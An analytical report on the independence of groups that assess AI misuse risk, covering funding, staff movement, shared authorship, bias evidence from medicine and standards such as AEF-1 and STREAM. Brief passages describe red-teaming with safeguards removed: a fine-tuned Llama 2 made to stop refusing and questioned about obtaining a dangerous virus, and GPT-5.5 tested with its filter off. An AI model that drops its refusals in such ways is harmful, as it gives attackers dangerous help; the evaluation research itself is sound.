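Donoughe's move directly connects two of the five groups, RAND and SecureBio. He will work at RAND on preparing institutions for disruption from AI. He will also remain a senior adviser to SecureBio on research and policy, and expects to stay involved in its study of models that surpass human experts. Neither group develops AI, so the move gives him no obvious reason to favour a developer. But if RAND and SecureBio publish similar views about biological risk in the next few years, he may have contributed to both.

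Anjali Gopal moved in the other direction, from SecureBio to Anthropic. A move like that can help a developer take biological risk seriously, since the person already knows what a good test looks like. But it also means that SecureBio's evaluators may be assessing a former colleague's work, and the rest of the staff can see that a job at a client is a realistic next step. Mueller praises SecureBio's AI team for having "resisted the temptation" to join a biotech or AI firm "in pursuit of riches", a temptation that has presumably grown since Anthropic's listing.

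Moves between funders get less attention than moves to developers, but they can matter as much to a group looking for money. Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving before he left. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records that Coefficient Giving's $4 million grant to SecureBio came under its biosecurity programme, so he may have had no part in funding any of the five. However, he and Shavit both appear in the acknowledgements of Zaremba's essay on AI resilience, which suggests that he contributes outside his own programme. Berger also says that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation share notes. That can prevent wasted effort, but if a group loses one funder's trust, the other might already know why.

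Nearly all the people in the table went to a funder or a developer. Christiano is harder to classify. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked on evaluating models for the US government. He now sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI and still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a research contract with SecureBio. In his government role, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

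### Shared authors

The groups' main publications on misuse overlap most in biology.

| Publication | Lead group | Links to other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of epidemic risk (2025) | FRI | Two SecureBio authors, Donoughe and Jon Sanders; also Righetti, who built GovAI's bioterrorism model |
| Bioterrorism model (2025) | GovAI, outside the five | FRI helped to run the survey of reviewers |
| Review of developers' biology tests (2025) | Epoch AI | Donoughe commented on the draft |
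| Models of cyber attacks (2025) | SaferAI | A RAND author; RAND's scale for ranking attackers |
| Attack-planning exercise (2024) | RAND | Gryphon Scientific, also outside the five |

Donoughe is connected to three of these groups' work on biology, as an author, a commenter and the former head of SecureBio's AI group. Sanders worked on FRI's forecasts and now runs SecureBio's foundational research, which includes laboratory studies of uplift that could confirm or contradict those forecasts.

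Commenting on a draft, as Donoughe did for Epoch, is a much weaker link than authorship. SaferAI's link to RAND is also fairly weak, because only one of the twenty authors was from RAND. SaferAI's use of RAND's attacker scale may matter more. If the scale sorts attackers badly, both organisations could misjudge the same threats even if nobody influenced anyone else.

### What agreement is worth

When separate teams agree, their agreement is evidence because they're unlikely to have made the same mistake. If they share an author, a panel or an assumption, one mistake can affect all of their answers. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose *n* teams estimate the same quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the correlation between any two teams' errors is ρ. The average of their answers is then as precise as the average of this many fully separate ones:

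effective number of teams = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Three teams count as three independent teams if their errors are uncorrelated. They count as 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5, and as only about 1.15 if it is 0.8. Adding teams doesn't help much once errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred teams would count as fewer than two.

Nobody has measured the correlation between these groups, but it affects how much weight their results deserve when they agree. Three of their best-known results on biology are similar. In Righetti's model, AI raises the annual risk of an epidemic about 6.7-fold. The model's reviewers estimated a sixfold rise, and FRI's panel estimated a fivefold rise. Someone could cite all three as independent evidence that AI multiplies the risk by five to seven.

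The three results are far from independent. Righetti built the model and also co-wrote FRI's study. FRI helped run the survey of Righetti's reviewers, who had read the report before they answered. Both surveys drew on biosecurity specialists and superforecasters, and some people may have taken part in both. The results also concern different scenarios and different advances in AI, so part of their similarity could be chance. Together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

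RAND's planning exercise and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used different models and tasks, and neither found a clear benefit from AI. They have no known funders in common, although RAND hasn't named the donors behind its exercise. No shared author or panel explains their agreement, so a sceptic who counts them as two separate results has a stronger case than someone who counts the three forecasts as three.

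When two people with the same training, employer and data still reach opposite conclusions, they have probably found a real difficulty in the evidence. A dissenting note from inside one of these author groups would therefore be more informative than another joint paper, but medians tend to hide that kind of dissent.

### The shortage of qualified people

Keeping these groups strictly apart would deprive them of expertise they can't easily replace. Judging whether AI helps someone make a virus requires practical knowledge of virology and skill at getting a model to perform at its best. Judging cyber misuse requires people who know how attacks work in practice, and most of them have better-paid work to do. Most of the experts SaferAI approached for its cyber panel didn't join.

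The careers of SecureBio's leaders would be hard to copy. Donoughe spent 16 years as a research biologist before he started testing AI. His successor, Jasper Götting, trained as a laboratory virologist, worked on equipment to prevent pandemics, and then helped lead work on the VCT. Mueller says the team works with every frontier developer and every major government AI agency. If a developer, a regulator and a forecaster each needed advisers who had never worked with the other two, most of them would have to rely on less qualified people.

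Government isn't an easy alternative source, because official AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere have had difficulty keeping staff, Berger told Smith. He thinks philanthropy can train people whom regulators later hire. Coefficient Giving already pays for much of this training, which serves developers as well as their critics. It has supported MATS, a research programme whose organisers report that 80% of alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, including at AI companies. It has also supported BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people, some of them now at major developers. Many future evaluators will therefore have taken the same courses as the people they evaluate, with support from the same donor.

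Christiano's recusal prevents him from judging OpenAI's models for the government while helping to oversee the company. The drawback is that it also removes him from the government's evaluations of every other developer's models, which are part of the work he was there to do.

However, the shortage is a weaker excuse than it seems. Many virologists know little about AI, and 57 of them helped SecureBio write the VCT. RAND's exercise suggested teams that combined different specialists, so no one person needed every skill. A well-funded group can combine authors and reviewers in the same way, and choose at least some of them from outside the usual circle. FRI could have asked virologists with no connection to SecureBio to write the VCT scenario, and still had SecureBio explain the test to them.

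Outsiders like these would take longer to brief and would make some beginners' mistakes about AI. But they would be less likely to repeat everyone else's mistakes, and by the formula above, adding one team that makes different errors helps more than adding several that make the same ones.

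## Whether money, staff and access shape methods and results

In late 2023 a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, *Propaganda or Science*, accused Coefficient Giving of paying for research that was "always going to give the same result no matter the state of the world". Accusations like this combine three claims that need different evidence: that funders decide which questions researchers study, that developers decide which methods researchers can use because they control access to the models, and that whoever pays for a study gets a more welcome answer. There is good evidence that money affects the choice of questions. The evidence that access affects methods is mixed, and there is too little evidence to settle whether payment changes answers.

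### Much biology, little fraud

Most of the five groups' work on misuse is about biological attacks. SecureBio's AI tests cover little else, FRI's misuse panels forecast epidemics, and the main misuse studies by RAND and Epoch are also about biology. SaferAI is the exception, since six of its nine cyber models describe ordinary crimes such as extortion and payment fraud. None of the groups' main publications estimates how much AI adds to romance scams, fake sexual images or harassment, which affect far more people in a normal year than bioterrorism does.

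This pattern matches the concerns of the main funder, Coefficient Giving. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* reports that Coefficient Giving considers pandemics and advanced AI the two risks most likely to do permanent damage to humanity's future. A study of AI-enabled pandemics covers both. None of the funder's narrower grants to these groups was for work on fraud.

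The funder didn't have to steer anyone to get this result. SecureBio exists to prevent pandemics and would presumably study them whoever funded it. A funder can change what a field studies just by choosing which organisations can afford to grow. The subject also attracts press coverage. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) open an article on AI and bioweapons with headlines from *Foreign Policy*, Vox and the *New York Times* that together suggest any malicious person could soon have a sophisticated biological weapon.

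The case for concentrating on catastrophes is reasonable. Founders Pledge, a donor adviser that has also given money to SecureBio, argues that governments spend billions on health security but mostly ignore the most extreme pandemics, so private donors have to fill the gap. Banks and security companies already have commercial reasons to measure fraud.

The potential harm is also much larger, but only if the groups' own figures are roughly right. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Valuing each death at $1 million, far less than the US government does, gives $12 billion, or about fifteen times the $813 million in ransoms that Chainalysis counted in 2024. But at the low end of Righetti's range, there are no extra deaths. Funders who use such estimates to justify their choice of subject are also relying on numbers produced because of that choice.

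Aharony (2026) argues in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that researchers know surprisingly little about what models trained directly on biological data can do. Epoch has catalogued more than a thousand of these models, and RAND's European branch is reviewing the literature on them, but Aharony finds few published experiments on what they would let an attacker do. One reason is that people with the necessary skills are still training in universities or earning large salaries in industry, a shortage that a new grant wouldn't quickly fix.

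Staff backgrounds also affect which question researchers ask first. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, AI researchers look for ways a model could help someone build a weapon, while biosecurity practitioners start with whatever limits attackers most. One such limit may be motive, since nearly anyone who wants to cause harm can find something cheaper and easier to control than a virus. These nonprofits have measured how much models help people build weapons far more thoroughly than they have measured motive.

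### What access makes possible

Some findings depend on a developer's cooperation. SecureBio found useful answers inside GPT-5.5's refusals, which would have been hard if OpenAI hadn't switched off the outer filter, because the filter would have blocked many of the same questions. There is also less doubt about the effect of refusals in Hong and colleagues' study than in RAND's 2024 exercise, because Hong and colleagues' models ran without safety classifiers.

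Groups without this access rely on what developers publish, as SaferAI did for its Cybench score and Ho and Berg did for their review of biology tests. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that many rigorous audits need more than sending a model questions and reading its answers.

Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so outsiders who test models without permission risk a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

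Access to models explains less about the methods of groups that use panels. FRI would probably still survey forecasters even if every developer gave it access to their models, because no test of a model can show how likely an epidemic is in 2028. Its president became known for forecasting tournaments, and SaferAI's leaders brought their method from risk management. SaferAI used Claude in place of most human panels to save time and money, so a larger budget would have changed its method more than access to an unreleased model would have.

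Researchers don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. In 2023 a SecureBio team trained Meta's Llama 2 to stop refusing requests and had volunteers question it about obtaining a dangerous virus. They couldn't have modified a closed model this way without its developer's help. Published demonstrations may therefore make open models look worse than closed ones. Part of the difference is real, though, because an attacker can remove an open model's refusals as easily as researchers can.

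### Who paid and what they found

If funding biased results in a simple way, estimates of danger would be lower when AI developers paid for the work and higher when the funders were worried about catastrophe.

| Work | Main source of money | Simple bias predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment | OpenAI | Low danger | "Critical" concern about expert attackers; some refusals gave useful answers |
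| FRI's 2025 panel | Coefficient Giving | High danger | Risk rises fivefold if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| FRI's later survey | Coefficient Giving | High danger | Median risk falls from 0.3% to 0.2% after the laboratory trial |
| RAND's 2024 exercise | Gifts, possibly including Coefficient Giving's | High danger | No measurable help from AI |
| Epoch's review of biology tests | Coefficient Giving, with some developer fees | Unclear | Tests give no strong evidence of danger, but precautions are justified |
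| SaferAI's cyber models | Not published | Unclear | Damage rises in seven of nine |

Only the result from FRI's first panel fits the prediction. Three results go against it, although RAND's result counts only if Coefficient Giving's money helped pay for the exercise. Brent and McKelvey's paper for RAND, which argued that existing models already raise the risk, would fit if a worried donor had paid for it, but RAND has so many sources of money that the paper isn't evidence for or against the prediction. Hong and colleagues' trial had money from both camps, so we can't use simple bias to predict its result.

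The table is also a weak test because nobody knows what an unbiased result would be. FRI's later survey gave a lower figure than before, 0.2%, but that might still be ten times too high. Checking this would require a similar survey by a group whose funders had no view on AI, and no such survey exists.

The prediction also rests on too simple a view of developers' interests. A company wants regulators to think its models are safe, but it may also want customers to think they are powerful. A company that sells only closed models can also benefit from fear of open ones. In 2023 Anthropic warned that models without safeguards could speed up attackers' work, and that these risks might materialise within two to three years. Anthropic may have believed this or found the warning useful, but in either case a developer was raising the estimate of danger.

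### The 2023 charge and the replies

*Propaganda or Science* examined the sources on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI policy paper that argued some future models might be too dangerous to release with open weights. *Propaganda or Science* counted a source as useful only if it showed both that a model gave people information they couldn't easily find elsewhere and that missing information was a serious obstacle for attackers.

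None of the sources passed. Some only speculated, and Anthropic's warnings relied on data it hadn't published. In the one relevant experiment, students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, but no group of students tried to find the same information with a search engine. SecureBio's study of Llama 2, which came out while the author was writing, had no such group either. When critics objected that the model's training on virology papers might explain its answers, the team revised the paper to say that the training had made no real difference. The author could find no experiment in the paper to support this claim.

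The essay then described the funding. Two of the student experiment's authors worked at SecureBio, which had received about $1.4 million from Coefficient Giving. GovAI had received at least $5 million, the Center for AI Safety at least $4 million, and two others much smaller amounts. These sums total about $11 million, but the essay doesn't show how much of that money paid for the research in question.

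The author suggested two explanations. Coefficient Giving might sincerely have wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and the researchers had unfortunately left out the comparison needed to find out. Or it might have wanted research to cite in support of a policy it already favored. The truth could also lie in between.

A co-author of the Llama 2 study replied that a comparison group using a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the team had considered and rejected one. The co-author still thought future open models would be dangerous, because a good model works like a cheap expert tutor, and asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years. The essay's author answered that models might speed up all laboratory work, much as spreadsheets did, and that this would probably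 be good for the world overall.

Others in the discussion defended the GovAI paper by pointing to a footnote saying that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. The essay's author conceded that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but noted that the paper also called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be dangerous.

One person who had spent 18 months at a research organisation funded by Coefficient Giving could recall only one project that the funder had suggested. Another pointed out that the funder had also paid for sceptical work, citing *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023). Montague argues that AI does little to help people cause a biological catastrophe, and thanks Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, for its support.

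Montague argues that a pathogen's spread depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets, so no software can calculate it from the pathogen's genes. An attacker with a new pathogen would have to test it repeatedly in realistic conditions, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Lone attackers couldn't afford this, so Montague concludes that governments would do better to look for signs of large testing programmes than to restrict access to tools.

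Montague's model is theoretical because there are few data. It covers only new pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe, so it doesn't refute estimates like FRI's, which would include a familiar virus that killed 100,000 people. But it shows that Coefficient Giving's support didn't require an alarming conclusion. One paper can't show what the funder's grantees tend to conclude, and nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of all its grantees in this field.

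The essay's author had also complained that online forums in the field ignored a sceptical paper, possibly this same one, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Montague worked. If so, the funder paid for both sceptical and alarming work, and readers mainly shared the alarming work. A commenter similarly suggested that the pattern had more to do with what people in AI safety find interesting than with who paid.

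RAND's exercise is better evidence against the harsher explanation. It was under way when the essay appeared. Asked about its design, the essay's author disliked that the teams couldn't use printed textbooks while the language models had probably learned from some, which would favour the teams with AI. The author added that Coefficient Giving had given RAND about $15 million and that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of a body that helps choose Anthropic's board. The exercise still found no measurable benefit from AI.

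The 2023 experiments are still flawed. A study without a comparison group can't show uplift, whoever pays for it, and policy papers shouldn't have cited one as if it could. The co-author's account suggests that the team knew what the study lacked and went ahead anyway. That is harder to excuse than an oversight, but the team could have done it without a funder's instructions.

### The sceptics' employers and funders

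Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) made the sceptical case more formally in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the published evidence on whether language models help people plan an attack and whether specialised biological models help them design a pathogen. They concluded that neither kind of model posed an immediate risk, but that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the danger from future models.

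Peppin and colleagues found four studies on planning, including the uncontrolled student experiment and RAND's. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or saying whether the result was significant. Peppin and colleagues write in a caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

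All three studies with a comparison group also involved Gryphon Scientific, RAND's partner, as Peppin and colleagues point out. A flaw in Gryphon's usual approach could have affected all three, so their results shouldn't count as fully independent.

The review says little about whether models can help with failed experiments, and mentions the VCT only briefly as a possible way to study this. By the time the review appeared in June 2025, o3 had already matched the best team of virologists on that test. The review is therefore a fair summary of the early evidence on planning, but it doesn't settle the question SecureBio's work raised.

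Three of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere and one at Mistral AI, which both train language models and have published the weights of some of them. The review recommends paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole. That would suit both companies, as simple bias would predict, but the other nine authors worked at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Aharony, who is much more worried about biological models, also wants more research on them. The acknowledgements don't name a funder, so readers can't trace the review's funding as the 2023 essay traced the other side's.

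People's existing views of a risk can shape their conclusions as much as their funding does. Peppin and colleagues find some reassurance in estimates that only about 30,000 people have the skills and materials to make a dangerous pathogen. One of their sources is US Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt, who co-authored the student experiment. The testimony's title refers to "agents as lethal as nuclear devices". Someone who thinks a single attacker is enough may find 30,000 frighteningly large, even if it seems small to a person who expected millions.

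### What medicine has found

Medical researchers have compared far more studies by funding source. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled the results of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of other studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64% of sponsored ones do.

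The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the range (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show anything.

Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding who got which treatment). So a study can pass the usual checks and still favor its sponsor. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways this could happen, including the choice of question, the design, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (ratio 0.83, range 0.70 to 0.98). Similarly, the summary of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report was milder than its detailed findings, though a single report isn't enough to establish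 a pattern.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in more recent work, covering 409 trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. Some of that gap may have an innocent explanation, because a company is more likely to pay for a whole trial when it already has good reason to think the drug works.

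Industry-sponsored drug trials are most comparable to AI assessments when a developer pays for an assessment of its own model, but drug companies usually have more control than AI developers do. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found only one in which academics entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor. SecureBio runs its own tests and has the final say over its reports, so its clients have fewer ways to influence the result.

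Philanthropists who fear a catastrophe have no product to sell, so the medical evidence is almost no help in judging how strongly they prefer some answers. Kalkar and colleagues call for research on when and how such pressures affect evaluators' judgement.

### Too few studies, and some that nobody sees

The medical researchers could detect a modest bias because they had so much data. Their 75 papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 64%, a researcher would need about 200 studies with developer funding and another 200 without. The five groups have published a handful, with different methods and on different questions, so a bias as large as the one in medicine could easily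 go undetected.

Selective publication could hide funders' influence even in a larger sample. Suppose a developer commissions ten honest assessments, of which five are alarming and five are reassuring. If it publishes four of the reassuring reports and one of the alarming ones, 80% of the public reports are reassuring, even though no evaluator altered its findings. A funder worried about AI misuse could create the opposite impression by renewing grants only to groups that find something alarming.

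Developers and evaluators keep some results private, often for safety. Outsiders then can't tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before their trial began, so people would have noticed if the result had never appeared. Private assessments leave no such public record, so outsiders don't know how many there have been.

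## Rules meant to protect independence

Nobody can yet measure how strongly funding influences these groups' findings, so most of the rules try to remove opportunities for influence. Evaluators have written a standard for themselves, Illinois and California have passed laws on AI auditors, and the European Commission is paying for biological tests with public money. The rules are designed mainly for model tests and company audits, so they fit forecasting panels and risk models much less well.

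### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI models in the public interest, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio helped write the standard, and SecureBio has published an account of how it applies each of the five parts. The invitation to the forum's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum* from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists speakers from RAND, SecureBio and METR.

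Evaluators first need enough access to the model. According to Adan and colleagues, they must at least be able to ask it open-ended questions, and ideally be able to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat their tests. SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. With both, it can see what the model would give an ordinary user and what it would give someone who defeated the safeguards. But SecureBio can't make a developer provide either version. If it has too little access, it says so in its report, which warns readers but doesn't give them the missing result.

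Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle disputes over access and "insufficient evidence" to count as a formal finding. A developer that withheld information would then have a visible gap in its record. This would probably work only if a law required the assessment, since a developer that objected to the arbitrator could otherwise cancel the assessment.

The rules on conflicts of interest forbid payment that depends on the result. They also require people to stay out of an assessment if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Shareholdings are fairly easy to check, but that rule wouldn't cover an evaluator who hopes to work for the company, and the prospect of a job could be a stronger temptation than a few shares.

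The third part gives evaluators control over the scope of their work, their methods and how they present the results. SecureBio describes this as control of its own public reports. That control doesn't extend to a developer's summary of the same work, so OpenAI could omit the most surprising finding about GPT-5.5's refusals from its summary without breaking the standard.

SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, the model version and the testing period. It has also promised to start disclosing which tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. This will help readers judge whether a developer could have prepared for a test.

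The last part covers redaction of material that could help an attacker or is protected intellectual property. To decide what is dangerous, SecureBio checks the material against BioTIER, its own set of prompts that models should refuse, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments. Consulting outsiders is the better safeguard because otherwise SecureBio is using its own list to judge its own report.

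SecureBio itself is the only source for the claim that it follows these rules. Kalkar and colleagues write that there are not yet any criteria for certifying AI evaluators, or institutions to certify them. Evaluators therefore judge their own compliance, much as developers judge their own models.

Adan and colleagues also object that most of the people who wrote the standard came from organisations that already had the resources to meet it. Their concern is evaluators in Africa, but the objection also applies to some of the five groups. SaferAI built its cyber models from published scores, so it could not have met the access conditions, but that doesn't make it less independent of developers. If funders or regulators began to treat AEF-1 as a general mark of quality, they would favour groups that developers had chosen to give access.

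### Apollo Research and separate grants

Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, has a stricter policy on gifts. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists four rules:

- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, it accepts no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
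- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would lead to a misrepresentation of its research.

The first rule matches AEF-1. The third seems broader than AEF-1's rule on shares, because "financial interest" could include a consulting fee or a promised job. However, Apollo's short summary doesn't mention family members. The fourth might let Apollo turn down a client it expected to summarise Apollo's results misleadingly.

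The ban on separate grants is the biggest difference. A developer that pays for an evaluation gets work in return, and outsiders can compare the fee with what others charge for similar work. A grant has no market price and can be far larger than any fee, and the developer can stop giving without explaining why.

Apollo generally charges a fair market price for its evaluations, while SecureBio sometimes asks developers only to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money. An evaluator that profits from each contract loses more when a client leaves than one that only covers its costs. Apollo's policy removes the pressure that comes with gifts, but it leaves the commercial pressure to please customers and may increase it.

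Neither policy clearly settles how to treat money from a developer's affiliated foundation. SecureBio's $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation appears acceptable under AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it, because the money doesn't depend on any assessment and the foundation isn't itself a developer. SecureBio's main duty would be to disclose the grant as a relevant conflict whenever it assesses an OpenAI model. It should arguably do the same for models from Anthropic and Google, since a harsh report on a competitor could also please OpenAI.

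Apollo's rule, read literally, would allow the grant too, because OpenAI and its foundation are separate legal entities and an evaluator tests only the company's models. But the reason for the rule applies almost in full. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, and most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so an evaluator that offended the company could reasonably fear losing its next grant.

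Apollo could fix this by defining which donors count as part of a developer. One rule would include anyone who owns at least 5% of the developer. That would cover the OpenAI Foundation but not Dustin Moskovitz, even though his smaller stake in Anthropic may be worth more than $10 billion. Another rule would include donors who hold more than a set share of their wealth in the developer's stock. This could cover both, along with many Anthropic employees.

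A ban that wide would do a lot of damage. FRI, for example, couldn't quickly replace the money that Moskovitz and his wife provide through Coefficient Giving. It would be more practical to refuse grants from foundations that share directors with a developer, and to disclose other donors' interests.

Even the narrow version would have cost SecureBio its OpenAI Foundation grant, which has nothing to do with testing AI. SecureBio could avoid this by splitting its Detection division and AI group into separate organisations, each with its own director and board. The split would duplicate some administrative costs and make it harder for the two to work together.

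### Longer relationships and paid advice

A developer and an evaluator can also write protections into their contract. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as auditing firms must, and that evaluators rotate. Rotation is meant to counter the slow drift towards leniency that worries SecureBio's Jeff Kaufman. Replacing a whole organisation every few years would be hard because there are so few biology specialists. Changing the person who leads the assessment and writes its summary would be much easier, though the new lead would still work for an employer that wants the client to return.

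Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. They take the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Such a ban would affect SecureBio, which helps developers decide what to remove from their training data and later tests the resulting models. Its advice may well have made those models safer. Until other groups can give equally good advice, a ban could protect the independence of evaluations but weaken the models' safeguards.

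### STREAM and what an outsider can check

Rules about conduct don't help much if a report is too vague to criticise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests in the reports they publish with new models. Readers can use the checklist to grade those reports.

| Part of the checklist | Examples of what a reader can look for |
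|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would show a dangerous capability, or rule one out |
| Test construction and scoring | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | The exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | Who the human experts were, and how their test differed from the AI's |
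| Interpretation of results | What evidence would disprove the conclusion, and who disagreed with it |

Developers' documents give different numbers of questions for SecureBio's virology tests, and GPT-5.5 appears to have two different scores on another SecureBio test, World Class Biology. Readers could probably tell whether these differences are meaningful if they knew the exact version of the test and the model, the settings, and the normal variation between runs.

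Developers can't publish everything, because some details would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing the sensitive parts to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. Readers would then have to trust the third party instead of the developer alone. This works best if the third party had no role in making or running the test, but in biology that condition rules out quite a few qualified people.

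McCaslin and colleagues are clear that the checklist grades only how a test is reported, not the test itself or the judgement about risk. A developer could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly. McCaslin and colleagues also mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions testing for its diesel cars. A full description of a rigged test could score as well as that of an honest one, at least until someone repeated the test.

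A reader who has only the developer's report may also miss what it leaves out. One item on the checklist is whether the report describes notable disagreements about what the results mean. OpenAI and SecureBio disagreed about whether GPT-5.5's guardrails had improved, and OpenAI's account didn't mention this. It should have lost a mark for the omission, but a grader would have had to read SecureBio's separate report to know that.

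The same problem is worse for assessments that nobody publishes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before each assessment, and that every assessment lead to a public statement of its scope, overall result and limits. A public list of the plans would be even more useful, because people could ask about any assessment that never produced a statement.

The STREAM checklist doesn't cover who paid for a test or what other ties the testers have to the developer, so readers would also need AEF-1's disclosures. Donoughe and Nedungadi helped write both standards. Luca Righetti, who built GovAI's bioterrorism model, also helped write STREAM. People who run such tests know best which details matter, but they may be slow to demand something that their own reports lack.

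STREAM's first version applies to benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. It wasn't designed for forecasts, though several of its items could easily apply to them. FRI could state in its summaries who recruited the panel, who wrote the scenarios, how widely the answers varied and who funded the work.

### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't specify who decides whether they qualify.

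In Illinois, a lot will depend on what counts as financial independence. If any other income from developers disqualifies an auditor, SecureBio and Epoch AI would probably be ineligible, because developers pay them for licences or evaluations. That could exclude the people with the most relevant experience. FRI might pass, since it has no known developer funding, but it has never audited a company. If financial independence means only that developers don't own or control the auditor, nearly everyone would pass, including a group with a large grant from a developer's foundation.

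AB 1405, which California passed in September 2026, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration makes auditors easier to identify but doesn't by itself make them independent. A companion law, SB 813, lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a designated verifier.

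These laws probably don't apply to groups that only publish risk estimates. FRI, SaferAI and Epoch don't verify a particular company's compliance. SecureBio's paid assessments and the evaluations RAND plans under Canary are closer to audits, so SecureBio and RAND may have to register for that work, depending on how California defines an auditor.

It makes sense to leave the estimates unregulated, because requiring registration before anyone could publish a probability would burden a great deal of ordinary research and gain little. But an auditor in Illinois who has to judge a company's assessment of catastrophic risk will need some idea of how large the risk is, and may use a figure from FRI or SaferAI. The estimate would then influence a legally required audit, even though the people who made it were not subject to the audit's independence rules. Auditors could address this by reporting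 who funded the estimates they use and how much their conclusions would change with a different number.

Existing estimates may also measure a different risk from the one a law covers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under Anthropic's bill but fall far below the threshold in FRI's 2025 forecast, so the panel's answer can't be used as an estimate of the risk defined in the bill. A developer that helps set such a threshold also helps decide which evidence evaluators need to produce.

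### When the regulator pays

The European Commission has avoided some of these problems by hiring evaluators itself. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological tests for the Commission's AI Office to support the EU's AI Act. It belongs to a consortium led by FAR.AI that also includes SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The consortium won the first lot of a tender for technical help on AI safety, and will monitor how AI could widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

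Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests such as the VCT, develop new ones, measure how well human experts do and build the systems to run the tests. Its announcement doesn't include the contract's value, so outsiders can't use it to compare the payment with SecureBio's income from developers. It also leaves out how the Commission will handle conflicts of interest.

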